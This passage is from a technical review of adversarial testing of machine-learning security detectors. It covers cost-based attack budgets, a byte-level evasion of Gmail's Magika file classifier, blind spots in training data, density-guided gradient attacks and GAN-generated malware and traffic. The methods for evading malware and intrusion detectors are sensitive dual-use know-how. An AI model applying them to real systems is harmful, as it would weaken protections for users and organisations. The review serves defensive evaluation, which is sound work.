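Here $g$ and $b$ express the feature constraints, for example that the ratio of two features must not exceed a third. The true label $y$ is +1 or −1 and $f$ is the classifier's score, so the classifier is wrong when their product is negative. An attack succeeds only if it meets both conditions. The tester gets a distance for every object and does not have to justify a particular limit. But L2 distance still depends on how the features are scaled, and the method needs constraints with usable gradients, so it suits sums and ratios better than rules about categories. The search may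 also miss the smallest possible change and return a larger one.

### Prices instead of distances

Attackers buy some of their features. Chen and colleagues analysed 6,125 posts offering Twitter accounts for sale on an underground forum. Accounts with user names of at most four characters cost $1,598 on average, while those with longer names cost $298. Shortening a name from five characters to four is the smallest possible change to that feature, but it moves the account into a group with an average price about five times as high. The reverse change saves money, and a distance cannot represent this difference because it is the same in both directions. These averages do not hold other features constant, so follower counts or account age may explain part of the price difference.

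Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, replace distance with cost altogether. Their example is a fraudster who sends $200 from an Android phone. Whether a switch to an iPhone counts as a small change is hard to say, but the switch certainly costs something. They give each feature its own price function $c_i$ and add up the prices:

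$$c(x, x') = \sum_i c_i(x_i, x'_i)$$

The functions can cover categorical as well as numerical features, and they can assign a higher cost to an increase than to a decrease. This budget limits the total cost across all features, whereas separate limits on each feature let an attacker change thirty features to the maximum as freely as a single feature.

Adding up the prices of individual features works less well when one purchase changes several of them. An older account may come with more followers, so counting separate prices for age and followers would overstate the cost. Kireev and colleagues avoided features that depend on one another and treated the rest as independent.

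A defender can work with inexact cost estimates as long as they are not too high. If a detector withstands every attack that costs up to $50 by a low estimate, it also withstands every attack that really costs up to $50. This stops being true if prices fall below the estimate, for instance because someone automates a task that used to take hours. A budget in dollars can also look more precise than it is. For the fraud data, Kireev and colleagues chose features for which they could outline a hypothetical way to make the change and estimate its cost.

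### When some attacks are worth more

A single cost limit doesn't account for what the attacker stands to gain. Suppose a test lets the attacker spend up to $50 per attack. If disguising a $20 transaction costs $30, the test records a success, although the attacker would lose $10. If disguising a $2,000 transaction costs $300, the test excludes the attack, although it would earn the attacker $1,700.

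Kireev and colleagues define the *utility* of an attack as its gain minus its cost, and assume that the attacker goes ahead only if the utility reaches some margin $\tau$. If the changes leave the gain unaffected, each object has its own cost limit:

$$c(x, x') \le \text{gain}(x) - \tau$$

They do not require the changed object to keep its true label, because an attack that achieves the attacker's goal within budget is a threat whether or not the label changes. For malware, the assumption of constant gain holds only if the edits keep the attack working.

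One of their experiments used about 600,000 financial transactions. The attacker could change the type of payment card, the email domain and the type of device. The attack could get close to 100% of the test examples past an undefended neural network, with an average profit of $125.

They then tried adversarial training with both kinds of budget. On a dataset of home loans, training with one cost limit for everyone gave little protection against attackers who pursued profit, and in one setting their profit rose. Training with limits based on gain improved resistance to both kinds of attacker. A tester who uses a flat budget could miss this difference, because the limit stays the same however much the attacker stands to gain.

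They also tested a very simple defence, blanking out every feature the attacker could change, which makes attacks within the attacker model impossible. For detecting Twitter bots, accuracy fell only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so a more elaborate defence could offer almost no improvement. For transactions it fell from 75.5% to 68.5%, and for home loans from 68.0% to 55.6%, where guessing gives about 50%. A hardened classifier should be more accurate than this baseline, since otherwise the operator could simply drop the features.

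### Features that cost almost nothing to change

Full price lists are rare, so Chen and colleagues use a coarser division. A *low-cost feature* is one that an attacker can set to almost any value without appreciable time, effort or money. For Twitter spam accounts they name eight, including the length of the profile description and the number of tweets. They then train classifiers to satisfy five properties:

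- *Monotonicity.* Increasing a chosen feature never lowers the malicious score if everything else stays the same. For features such as the number of followers, the direction is reversed, so that an attacker has to buy followers to look harmless.
- *Stability.* Changing one low-cost feature to any value moves the score by no more than a fixed amount.
- *High confidence.* If the classifier is at least 98% confident that an object is malicious, changing low-cost features does not make it pass. The Twitter experiment allowed one such feature to change at a time.
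- *Redundancy.* To get past a confident detection, the attacker has to change low-cost features from at least two different groups.
- *Small neighbourhood.* If no feature changes by more than a given number of standard deviations, the score changes only by a limited amount.

A solver checks each property for all possible inputs and either proves it or returns a counterexample, so the result does not depend on how well an attack searches. When Chen and colleagues tested neural networks with PGD instead, they had to record any failed attack as "unknown".

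The guarantees made the classifiers less accurate. The Twitter classifier that satisfied all five properties detected 81.6% of spam accounts with a false positive rate of 2.4%, compared with 87.0% and 2.3% for an ordinary tree ensemble. A classifier for websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency still detected 100% of them, but its false positive rate rose from 0.3% to 3.2%, which is a serious increase if such sites are rare.

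The guarantees also cover less than their names imply. For Twitter accounts, the small-neighbourhood property lets the score fall by 5 when features change by a tenth of a standard deviation. An account passes if its score is below 0, and 98% confidence corresponds to a score of about 3.9 under the logistic function that Chen and colleagues mention for turning scores into probabilities. A permitted drop of 5 is therefore enough to let such an account through. The high-confidence and redundancy properties also do not cover an attacker who changes cheap features from two groups at once, which by definition costs little more than changing those from one.

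### Thirteen bytes in Gmail's file scanner

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* uses a much simpler budget, the number of changed bytes. Gmail first searches attachments for known threats. A model called Magika then identifies the file type, and a scanner specialised in that type looks for malware. If Magika misidentifies a PDF, the PDF scanner may never examine it.

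| | Before the defence | After the defence |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knows | Everything, because Google had published the model that Gmail used | The design and training method, but not the parameters or a secret key |
| How the attacker finds the changes | With the model's own gradients | On 512 substitute models |
| Result | 13 changed bytes mislead Magika in 90% of cases | 50 changed bytes mislead it in 20% of cases |

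The Gmail study's figure of 13 bytes comes from tests on seven common file types, with changes that kept the file format valid. Without that requirement, five bytes were enough to reach 90% in a test of 1,130 files of 113 types. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, so 13 bytes are just under 1% of its input, though a far smaller share of a large attachment.

The 90% is the rate at which Magika misidentified files, not the share of malware that reached an inbox. The researchers tested the complete Gmail system with one malicious PDF, which arrived. That file also had to get past other checks, and the method used might make a recipient less likely to open it. The researchers confirmed that the files in this demonstration still did harm, but they did not confirm this exhaustively for every format.

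The paper questions its own unit of measurement. It gives two reasons why small changes matter for pictures and text. A person decides what a picture shows, so a large change may alter its true label. People also often see the same picture as the model, so they would notice heavy distortion. Malware, by contrast, is defined by the harm it does, so a file that still steals passwords after a thousand of its bytes are changed is still malware. More changes are not necessarily more visible either, since someone viewing a web page cannot see how much text its hidden comments contain. Attackers already produce versions of the same malware that differ almost completely.

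The researchers still count changed bytes because the count gives some indication of how difficult an attack is and lets them compare defences. Changing a larger part of a file usually makes evasion easier, and success after very few changes indicates a fragile model. This justifies using bytes to compare models, but not assuming that attackers must stay under a byte limit. Most common binary formats have room for more than a thousand freely chosen bytes, so an attacker has no need to stop at 50.

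The defence, which Gmail has adopted, scrambles the file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them, using one round of AES encryption. Attack success fell from 90% to 20% partly because the attacker also lost access to the deployed model. Without scrambling, retraining Magika from a different random start and keeping the new version private reduced success with ten changed bytes from about 90% to 35% for an attacker with one substitute model. Training more substitutes restored most of that success. Against the scrambled model, 512 substitutes achieved only 20% with 50 changed bytes, which suggests that the scrambling contributed. The defence targets changes computed on other models, so an attacker who obtains the key and parameters, or who can query the system on a large scale, may still get through. Changing many bytes at random also sometimes works.

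### Success as a curve

Testing at a single budget can make a defence look better or worse than it is. In the same study, adversarial training protected Magika against changes up to the number of bytes used in training, but beyond that number the attack success rate rose to nearly 100%. A test at only one budget would have missed this change. Plotting the success rate against the budget shows where protection ends and lets readers find the results for the attackers they have in mind.

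The attack's success rate should never fall as the budget grows, because every change that is possible for $10 is also possible for $30. If the measured rate does fall, the search has missed changes that would have succeeded. This happened in Kireev and colleagues' comparison of search methods on the transaction data, which averaged success rates over three classifiers.

| Search method | Up to $10 | Up to $30 | No cost limit |
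|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Greedy | 45.3% | 56.6% | 68.2% |
| A* variant | 42.4% | 55.6% | 53.5% |
| Basic Greedy | 42.4% | 55.5% | 53.8% |

All three searches change one feature at a time but rank the possible next changes differently. With a $30 budget, their results are almost equal. With no cost limit, two of them find fewer evasions than they did at $30, even though all the cheaper evasions are still available. A tester who used only the A* variant would have reported 53.5% when at least 68.2% was possible. Testers therefore need to compare the methods at every budget, because similar results at one budget don't guarantee similar results at another.

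Even Universal Greedy, the best of the three here, can miss cheap attacks. Kireev and colleagues compared it with an exhaustive method that finds the cheapest evasion among the changes they allowed. Half of the greedy attacks matched that minimum cost, but on average they cost 1.8 times as much, and a few cost over 100 times as much. When the gap is that large, an object can look safe at a budget of $10 even though an attack on it costs only a few cents.

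The tester can strengthen the search at each budget by using more steps, several random starting points, another method or more substitute models. The tester can then count an object as evaded at a given budget if any search found a working change within that budget, which also keeps the curve from falling. In the Gmail study, trying more candidate changes at each step helped until about 8,000 candidates, after which the gains became small. A plateau like this is a reasonable point to stop enlarging one search, but a different search may still do better.

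### Queries and the risk of exposure

An attacker can search longer on a private computer at little extra expense, but every query to the real target may leave a record. Kireev and colleagues let the attacker see the target's score for as many inputs as the search needs, and their cost function covers only the final changes. The search takes thousands of evaluations. If 2,000 test transactions cost ten cents each, the attacker would spend $200 on them to make an average profit of $125.

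For a query attack, the tester should plot a second curve showing success rate against the number of queries, with the permitted changes held fixed. If the target blocks an account after 100 queries, the relevant value is the success rate at 100, unless the attacker can open more accounts. An attacker who learns a reusable trick can also apply it in many later attacks without repeating the queries used to find it, so the report should give the total number of queries as well as the average per object.

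The calculation can include exposure even without a fixed limit. If each query has an independent probability $p$ of alerting the defender, the attacker remains undetected after $q$ queries with probability $(1-p)^q$. At 1% per query, this is 70% after 35 queries and 4% after 320, the number the winning team used in the phishing contest. Kireev and colleagues suggest subtracting the expected loss from the gain. With a gain of $2,000 and 35 queries, the expected gain falls to about $1,400, and further if the attacker also loses an infected machine when discovered. Real queries are not independent, since a defender may notice a long series of similar inputs, while an attacker may spread them over many addresses.

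Of the 53 studies in Dyrmishi and colleagues' 2025 review, 18 considered how much computing time, memory or querying an attack needs, another 11 acknowledged the issue, and 24 did not mention it. The studies that measured efficiency mostly reported running time, which is hard to compare between computers, and the review found no standard measure. It singles out one study for measuring success by the money a bank would lose.

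The right unit for exposure depends on the attacker. The infected office computer described earlier gives up after 20 blocked connections, so its curve should be plotted against blocked connections and end at 20. This attacker could carry out an attack that makes 300 attempts and has 15 blocked, but not one that makes 40 attempts and has 30 blocked.

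## Probing inputs that the training data barely cover

The more an attacker may change, the further the result can lie from every example in the training data. A region of feature space has *weak support* if it holds few or no training examples. The phrase is only a description, not an established term, and researchers also speak of low-density regions or blind spots. One simple measure of support at a vector $x$ is the share of the $n$ training examples $x_i$ that lie within a chosen radius $r$:

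$$\hat{p}_r(x) = \frac{1}{n}\,\big|\{i : d(x, x_i) \le r\}\big|$$

A tester sets a minimum level of training data coverage and counts any input below it as weakly supported. Training pushes the classifier's score towards the correct side of the decision threshold wherever there are examples. For inputs far from any example, the score is an extrapolation that depends mostly on the kind of model.

### How three models extrapolate

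Suppose a detector uses a single feature, the average gap $x$ between login attempts from one address. Two malicious training examples have gaps of 1 and 2 seconds, and two benign ones have gaps of 4 and 5 seconds. A positive score raises an alarm. A decision tree gives a score of 1 below 3 seconds and −1 otherwise. A linear model computes $3 - x$. A kernel model adds up contributions from the training examples, each of which fades with distance:

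$$s(x) = e^{-(x-1)^2} + e^{-(x-2)^2} - e^{-(x-4)^2} - e^{-(x-5)^2} + 0.1$$

| Gap | Training examples nearby | Decision tree | Linear model | Kernel model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | Malicious | 1 | 1 | 1.45 |
| 5 seconds | Benign | −1 | −2 | −1.27 |
| 60 seconds | None | −1 | −57 | 0.10 |

All three models classify the training examples correctly, but they respond differently to an attacker who waits a minute between guesses, which still allows 1,440 guesses a day. The tree assigns the attack the score of its outermost branch. The linear model continues its trend and rates the attack as far more benign than any benign training example. In the kernel model, every training example's contribution is almost zero, so the score is close to the constant 0.1 and the model raises an alarm. It catches the attack by luck, because a constant of −0.1 would fit the training examples just as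 well and let the attack through. It would also raise an alarm for a harmless script that logs in once a minute.

Many neural networks behave like the linear model. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that networks built from linear pieces, a very common design, almost always give high-confidence predictions far from the data. It also proposes a training method that lowers this confidence, but the method is for inputs with a fixed range, such as images, and byte counts and waiting times have no comparable upper limit.

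### Infeasible, rare and borderline inputs

Weak support is easy to confuse with infeasibility or rarity. Support depends on what the developers happened to collect, feasibility on what an attacker can build, and rarity on how often a detector meets an input once it is in use. Malicious files are rare on most computers but make up half of the EMBER2024 training set. Conversely, a new video-call program can produce a large share of a company's traffic within a week of its release, although the training data contain none of it.

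*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) proposes estimating, before deployment, what share of the expected inputs will fall in regions with too little training data. Methods that flag individual unusual inputs do not measure this share. A system may receive few inputs that look like outliers but many valid ones from these regions.

Being close to the decision boundary is also different from being in a region with little training data. In the linear model above, a gap of 3 seconds lies exactly on the boundary and a gap of 60 seconds is very far from it. Borderline scores often occur where data is plentiful, because malicious and benign examples overlap there.

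The following table combines support with feasibility for network flows.

| | Feasible | Infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| Well supported | 14 packets in 2.6 seconds with an average gap of 0.2 seconds, like thousands of recorded password-guessing flows | The same flow with an average gap of 0.25 seconds, close to real records but inconsistent with its own duration |
| Weakly supported | One password guess a minute, when all recorded attacks made one every few seconds | Two packets that together carry 50 million bytes |

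An error in the right-hand column does not help an attacker. Errors on feasible, well-supported flows do, but developers can measure them because an ordinary test set contains many such flows. An attacker can also send feasible flows with weak support, which the developers have probably never tested. Such a flow reveals a blind spot if it is malicious and the detector passes it.

### Guiding an attack towards benign examples

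Sparse training data also causes trouble for attackers. Battista Biggio's group, one of the two that introduced gradient attacks in 2013, addressed the problem in that early work. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) starts from an ordinary gradient attack, which lowers the score $\hat{g}(x)$ of the target or a surrogate while keeping $x$ within a distance $d_{\max}$ of the original vector $x^0$. The search may end in a flat area without training examples where the score is still above the threshold. Even if a surrogate's score is below the threshold there, the target may extrapolate differently, so the attacker cannot rely on the result.

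Biggio and colleagues therefore add a second term to the attacker's objective:

$$\min_{x} \; \hat{g}(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{benign}} k\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

The sum estimates the density of benign examples. Each of the $n$ benign examples $x_i$ adds a bump $k$ that is highest at $x_i$ and fades over a distance set by $h$. The weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly the attack favours regions with many benign examples, and with $\lambda = 0$ the attack only lowers the score.

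The plain attack can stall against the neural network in their experiments. The network's score $g$ runs from 0 to 1, and its gradient contains the factor $g(1-g)$. At a score of 0.9999 this factor is about 0.0001, so small changes to the file barely affect the score and the search stops after a few steps. The density term has its own gradient, which points towards nearby benign examples and keeps the search moving until the score starts to fall.

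The density term also makes the attack's path longer, because the attack no longer follows the steepest descent of the classifier's score. Biggio and colleagues illustrate this with a handwritten 3 that a classifier should mistake for a 7. Without the density term, the score falls quickly and the final image hardly resembles a 7. The classifier mistakes it for one because it no longer looks like the 3s in the training data. With the term, the score falls more slowly and the image becomes a visible mixture of the two digits.

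The main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 benign PDF files. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe a file's structure, and the attacker could add up to 50 keywords but could not remove any. With the detectors set to a false positive rate of 0.5%, the density term had very different effects.

| Detector | Without the density term | With the density term |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Almost always evaded with 5 to 10 added keywords | Fewer evasions, because the path is less direct |
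| Kernel model | Harder to evade than the linear model | Clearly more evasions in some settings |
| Neural network | Seemed much more robust, because most searches stalled | Many more evasions |

A tester who ran only the plain attack would have picked the neural network as the safest detector only because the search had failed. Using the density term in every attack would have led the tester to underestimate the danger to the linear model. The attacks changed keyword counts, and Biggio and colleagues argue that a file with matching counts would be straightforward to make. The models and dataset are small by present standards, but the search can still stall in any attack that follows a gradient.

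Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, use a later, related term to keep changed feature vectors similar to unmodified malware, which makes the changes less noticeable to a defender who monitors the detector's outputs.

The same analysis suggests a defence in which the detector accepts only files in regions that contain many benign examples. An attacker would then have to imitate benign files closely, which may be impossible for a file that must also carry a working exploit. Biggio and colleagues expect this defence to raise the false positive rate, since unusual but harmless files would also trigger alarms.

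### Searching with and without density

A test that searches only regions with many benign training examples measures how well attackers can imitate ordinary inputs. It would leave out unusual attacks, such as password guessing at one guess a minute, so a detector that classified every unfamiliar input as benign could still do well.

A test that ignores the density of the training data will count artefacts as successful attacks. Some are feature vectors that match no real object. Others depend on how one particular model extrapolates, and they stop working when the developer retrains the model from a different random initialisation. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) notes that gradient attacks with a norm limit often produce statistical outliers, because a norm does not reflect correlations between features.

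*TabAttackBench* (2025) counts such outliers using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the mean of the data, adjusted for the spread and correlation of the features. It treats attacks that produce fewer outliers as less noticeable, which is true for a security classifier only if someone looks for outliers. The measure can also miss regions within the data that have few or no training examples. In the login example, the mean gap is 3 seconds, so a gap of 3 seconds has a distance of zero even though no training example has it. The mean would still have a distance of zero if the malicious and benign examples lay a hundred seconds apart.

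A tester can avoid both problems by searching with several values of $\lambda$, including zero, checking whether each successful attack is feasible, and recording how much support it has in the training data. Discarding all outliers would remove feasible attacks with little support along with the artefacts.

### Why density is hard to estimate

A tester can find gaps in the data for one feature by plotting it, but with many features, almost all of the input space contains no training data. If each feature is divided into ten ranges, three features give 1,000 cells. The 2,568 features of EMBER2024 give $10^{2568}$ cells, and the dataset has only 2.6 million training files.

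Distances also become less informative. If 2,568 features were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the distance between two random vectors would average about 72, with a standard deviation of about 1, so the nearest training examples would be hardly closer than the rest. Real features depend on one another, which makes the problem less extreme, but changing the scaling or $h$ can still change which objects seem unfamiliar.

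Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, found that density estimates like those in Biggio's attack worked poorly with hundreds or thousands of features. They instead measured the average distance from an input to its five nearest training examples, using the values inside a neural network. This is easier to compute reliably, but two objects that differ only in something the network ignores will seem identical.

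For malware, the size of a file's family is a cruder measure that doesn't require calculating distances. Joyce and colleagues found 6,787 malware families in EMBER2024. Twelve account for 34% of the malicious files, while 3,124 have five files or fewer. Family size depends on the names that antivirus products assign, and a file from a large family can still be unusual.

### Accurate but easy to attack

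Zhang and colleagues used their distance measure to test image classifiers hardened by adversarial training. They grouped test images by distance from the training data and attacked those the model classified correctly. The attacks tended to succeed more often as distance increased, which indicates that adversarial training had protected the model less well on images far from its training data.

They then changed the contrast and brightness of test images to produce new inputs. A person would still clearly see the same digits or clothes in these images. The results below come from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes), with pixel values scaled to between −0.5 and 0.5.

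| Images | Accuracy before the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, original | 98.2% | 9.7% |
| MNIST, multiplied by 0.9 | 98.3% | 15.2% |
| MNIST, multiplied by 0.9, plus 0.05 | 98.5% | 82.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, original | 86.1% | 6.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, multiplied by 0.9, plus 0.05 | 86.2% | 56.0% |

These rates use a limit that shrinks with the contrast. Under the original limit, the second row would be 75.2% instead of 15.2%, so part of the effect depends on how one measures the attacker's change. The 82.5% in the third row is hard to explain by the choice of measure.

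The model classified the altered images as accurately as the originals, so measuring accuracy did not expose their greater vulnerability to attack. Security testers should therefore attack inputs at each level of training-data coverage as well as count ordinary errors. The altered images also lay at almost the same distances from the training data as the originals, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that a defender could not reliably detect them by distance. This weakens their explanation that the images lie in regions with little training data, since the evidence for it is largely that the images were easy to attack. It remains to be tested whether a comparable shift, such as a slower link that lengthens every gap between packets, would weaken a hardened flow detector in the same way.

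### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier whose scores are unreliable on unfamiliar objects could pass those objects to an analyst instead of classifying them. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea, known as rejection, on Android malware. Its system, Transcendent, measures how badly a new app fits the class the classifier predicts for it, then calculates the share of known apps in that class that fit at least as badly. If the share is below a threshold, the system rejects the prediction.

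They trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the following four years. They report the average F1 over the test months. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Variant of Transcendent | No rejection | Accepted apps | Accepted apps, using the classifier's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate transductive | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Inductive | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
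| Cross-conformal | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

The system rejected about 26 apps a day, fewer than the 80 that, by one estimate, an average company could label. For the first two variants in the table, F1 on the rejected apps was zero, which means the classifier would have missed all the rejected malware. Barbero and colleagues conclude that it would have got every rejected app wrong, but an F1 of zero does not show this, because F1 does not count benign apps that pass correctly.

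The improvement is large, but it is weak evidence that Transcendent can detect inputs that the training data barely cover. Transcendent can use many measures of fit, and this experiment used closeness to the decision boundary of a linear model. By that measure, the password attack with a gap of 60 seconds fits the benign class better than any benign example, so the system would accept it with full confidence. Barbero and colleagues showed that borderline predictions are a good warning sign when malware changes gradually, but this attack is far from the boundary, on the benign side.

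Newer tests are less encouraging for rejection in general. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, compared ten Android malware classifiers and four configurations of Transcendent over 30 months up to December 2024. Each could reject a fixed number of apps per month. Rejection lowered F1 on the accepted apps for most classifiers but raised it for all four Transcendent configurations at every monthly limit. Without rejection, F1 declined over time for every method on the main dataset, though two other datasets showed no such decline.

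One of the ten classifiers, CADE, comes closer to measuring support because it scores an app by its distance from the centres of the known classes. Herzog and colleagues found that errors were concentrated among apps at ordinary distances rather than far from the centres, where this score should reveal them. New malware may often resemble known apps in the features the classifier uses. If so, looking for unfamiliar inputs will miss much of it.

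*DRMD* (2025) describes a system that learns to classify and reject inputs at the same time. With rejection, it beat earlier methods by an average of 14.5 points on a 100-point scale, but the gain varied greatly between settings (standard deviation 12.9).

All these experiments used malware that changed over time, and none of the attackers tried to avoid rejection. An adaptive attacker can use a density term like Biggio's to stay close to benign examples. A test of rejection should include this attacker and report detected, rejected and accepted inputs separately. Counting every rejection as a detection would make a system that rejects half of all benign files look better than it is.

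### Malware that antivirus products first missed

EMBER2024 includes a *challenge set* of 6,315 real files that none of about 70 antivirus products flagged when someone first submitted them to VirusTotal. In new scans at least 30 days later, five or more unrelated products detected each file. Joyce and colleagues kept these files out of the training set and tested their benchmark model on them, using the benign files from the ordinary test set for comparison.

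| Malicious files in the test | Number | Share of all files | ROC AUC | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 50% | 0.9969 | 0.9971 |
| Challenge set | 6,315 | 2% | 0.9542 | 0.5722 |

PR AUC, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct across all detection rates, depends on how common malware is in the test. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on the ordinary test set but only 0.02 on the challenge set, so the drop from 0.9971 to 0.5722 exaggerates the difference in difficulty. By ROC AUC, which is unaffected by the proportion of malware, a random benign file outscored a random malicious file in 0.3% of pairs on the ordinary test set and in 4.6% of pairs with the challenge files, about fifteen times as often. The challenge files are much harder, though the model still ranks most of them above most benign files.

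It is unclear whether the challenge files are hard because the training data barely cover them. Joyce and colleagues chose the files by antivirus results, and the training data may cover some of them well. Another test used 2,709 files from 75 families absent from the training data. These files made up only 0.9% of the test, yet PR AUC was 0.8992, far higher than for the challenge set, so a new family name is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. The dataset's split by date does not explain the gap either, since the challenge files come from all 64 weeks of collection.

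The labels also limit what the challenge set can test. A file counts as benign if no antivirus product detects it in the later scan. This includes malware that every product still misses after 30 days, so detecting it counts as a false positive. The challenge set contains only malware that antivirus products eventually detected, so the most successful evasions may be missing.

### A procedure for defenders

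Defenders can look for blind spots themselves:

1. Estimate support in at least two ways, such as distance to the nearest training examples and family size, and note where they disagree.
2. Collect feasible objects from thinly covered regions. Useful sources include lab attacks at unusual speeds, rare settings of common programs and newly released software. A generative model can suggest further candidates, but the tester still has to build them. Benign objects are needed as well, to measure false alarms.
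3. Label every object without using the classifier. The tester knows the label of an attack run in the lab. For a file found elsewhere, an analyst or a sandbox run can establish what it does.
4. Attack the malicious objects at each level of support, with and without a density term, within the limits of the attacker model.
5. Report the detection rate, the false positive rate and the attack success rate for each level, along with the number of objects.

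An invented example shows why the levels belong in separate rows.

| Support | Malicious files | Detected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 9,500 | 9,405 | 99% |
| Medium | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| Weak | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,805 | 98% |

The weak result in the third row is not visible in the overall rate of 98%. Because that row has only 100 files, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 50%. Weighting the rows by how often such files occur today, in the spirit of *Blind-Spot Mass*, gives a reasonable estimate for ordinary use. But attackers who discover the weakness can move all their files to the third row, so this estimate does not bound the risk from them.

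The obvious repair is to add the missed objects to the training data, but this can make a detector worse on other data. In *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026), detectors of Windows malware did much worse on a dataset full of obfuscated (deliberately disguised) files when they were not trained on it. Including that dataset in training made them worse on another large collection. After each such repair, the tester needs to measure every level again, including those where the detector used to do well.

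## Why generated samples may not represent real attacks

A *generated sample* is the output of a generative model such as a GAN or a diffusion model. These models can produce thousands of candidates for regions that the training data barely cover, and researchers have used them since 2017 to create attacks on malware and intrusion detectors. For a security classifier, a generated sample is usually a feature vector, so the objections to misclassified vectors apply here too. Further problems arise because the model learns from recorded data, and often from the outputs of a single detector.

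### MalGAN and IDSGAN

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an artificial sample. The discriminator $D$ receives real and artificial samples and estimates the probability that each one is real. Training alternates between them, so $D$ gets better at telling the two apart while $G$ gets better at preventing it:

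$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\ln D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\ln(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

If training goes well, the artificial samples have nearly the same distribution as the real ones. The formula has no term for whether a sample works as an attack.

*Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) introduced MalGAN, which represents a program as a vector $m$ of 160 zeros and ones, with a 1 for each system function that the program calls. The generator takes $m$ and ten random numbers and returns a vector $o'$ of functions to add. The result is $m' = m \mid o'$, which has a 1 wherever either vector has one. Every function in $m$ therefore stays in $m'$, which matters because a program that no longer calls the function for writing files may stop working.

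MalGAN replaces the usual discriminator with a substitute detector, trained on the target's labels for benign programs and for the generator's latest output. The generator then uses the substitute's gradients to lower the malicious score that the substitute assigns. Nothing in this process compares $m'$ with real malware or limits how many functions the generator adds, so it can output a vector with all 160 functions. Hu and Tan describe the generator's ability to move its output far from the target's training data as an advantage.

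Hu and Tan tested the method on about 180,000 programs, 30% of them malware. The detection rate of a random forest fell from 95.38% to 0.19%, and four of the five other detectors detected none of the changed malware. When the attacker and the detector used separate training data, the best detector still caught just 2.11%. Hu and Tan give no false positive rates, and they did not build or run any of the changed programs. They assume that the added calls do not break the program, which is plausible for an imported function that never runs. But if the detector records calls during execution, the program has to make each added call, and some could interfere with its work or end it.

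MalGAN also has to query the target many times. By the paper's numbers, each pass over the training data creates about 32,400 modified malware vectors for the target to label. The random forest's detection rate approached zero after about 40 passes, or about 1.3 million queries. An attacker with a private copy of the detector can make that many queries, but an outsider probing a company's network cannot. If the target accepts only files, the attacker would also have to build a program for every vector.

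*IDSGAN* (Lin, Shi and Xue, 2018) applied the idea to network traffic. The 41 features of its dataset, NSL-KDD, fall into four groups: basic properties of a connection, its content, statistics on the past two seconds, and statistics on the past 100 connections. For each type of attack, the paper labels some groups *functional* and keeps them unchanged. For denial of service, these are the basic properties and the two-second statistics, and the generator can set the other 23 features to any value within their range in the dataset.

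IDSGAN keeps an attack's functional features fixed and changes only the others. This assumes that the list of functional features is correct and that the other features can vary independently of them. The second assumption is doubtful. Suppose a flood opens 400 connections to a server within two seconds, all of them fail, and no other traffic arrives. The last 100 connections must then all be failures too. IDSGAN has to keep the two-second error rate at 100%, but it can set the error rate for the last 100 connections to zero, a combination that no traffic could produce.

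Seven detectors that had caught 73% to 85% of denial-of-service records caught less than 2% after the changes. When Lin and colleagues froze 12 more features, chosen at random, detection ranged from 0.62% to 70.97%, depending on the detector. The result therefore depends heavily on which features the generator may change. Some of their other success rates mean little because the detector caught few of the unmodified records. For attacks that try to gain access to a machine, they report a 100% reduction in detection by logistic regression, which had caught only 0.64% of the unmodified records. They acknowledge that they did not implement the attacks in raw traffic.

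### NIDSGAN's constraints

Zolbayar, Weisman and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN*, object that IDSGAN puts no limit on the features it changes. They also consider a fixed list of functional features too simple, since the features an attack needs can differ from one network to another. Their own generator adds a change $\Delta x$ to a real attack record and minimises

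$$L = L_{\text{evade}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{GAN}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{size}}$$

Here $L_{\text{evade}}$ is high if the detector still classifies the changed record as an attack, $L_{\text{GAN}}$ is high if a discriminator can distinguish the changed record from real attack traffic, and $L_{\text{size}}$ is high if the L2 norm of the change exceeds a limit.

The program also blocks changes to features that the protocol or type of attack determines, and to categories such as the network service. It keeps every other feature between the lowest and highest values recorded for that type of attack.

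These rules exclude many absurd records, but the ranges apply to one feature at a time. If one recorded attack has two packets and another carries 50 million bytes, the rules allow a record with both values. The ranges can also be too tight, because a working attack may be slower than any in the recording.

With access to the target's training data, the attack needed changes twice as large under the constraints to reach a success rate of 80%. Average success was 99% with this access, 85% without it, and 70% when the attacker also had very few samples. In a comparison under that last restriction, NIDSGAN reached 75% and IDSGAN 19%. Zolbayar and colleagues did not replay the flows on a real network, which they left to future work, so these success rates are for feature vectors rather than actual traffic.

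### Five ways to fail

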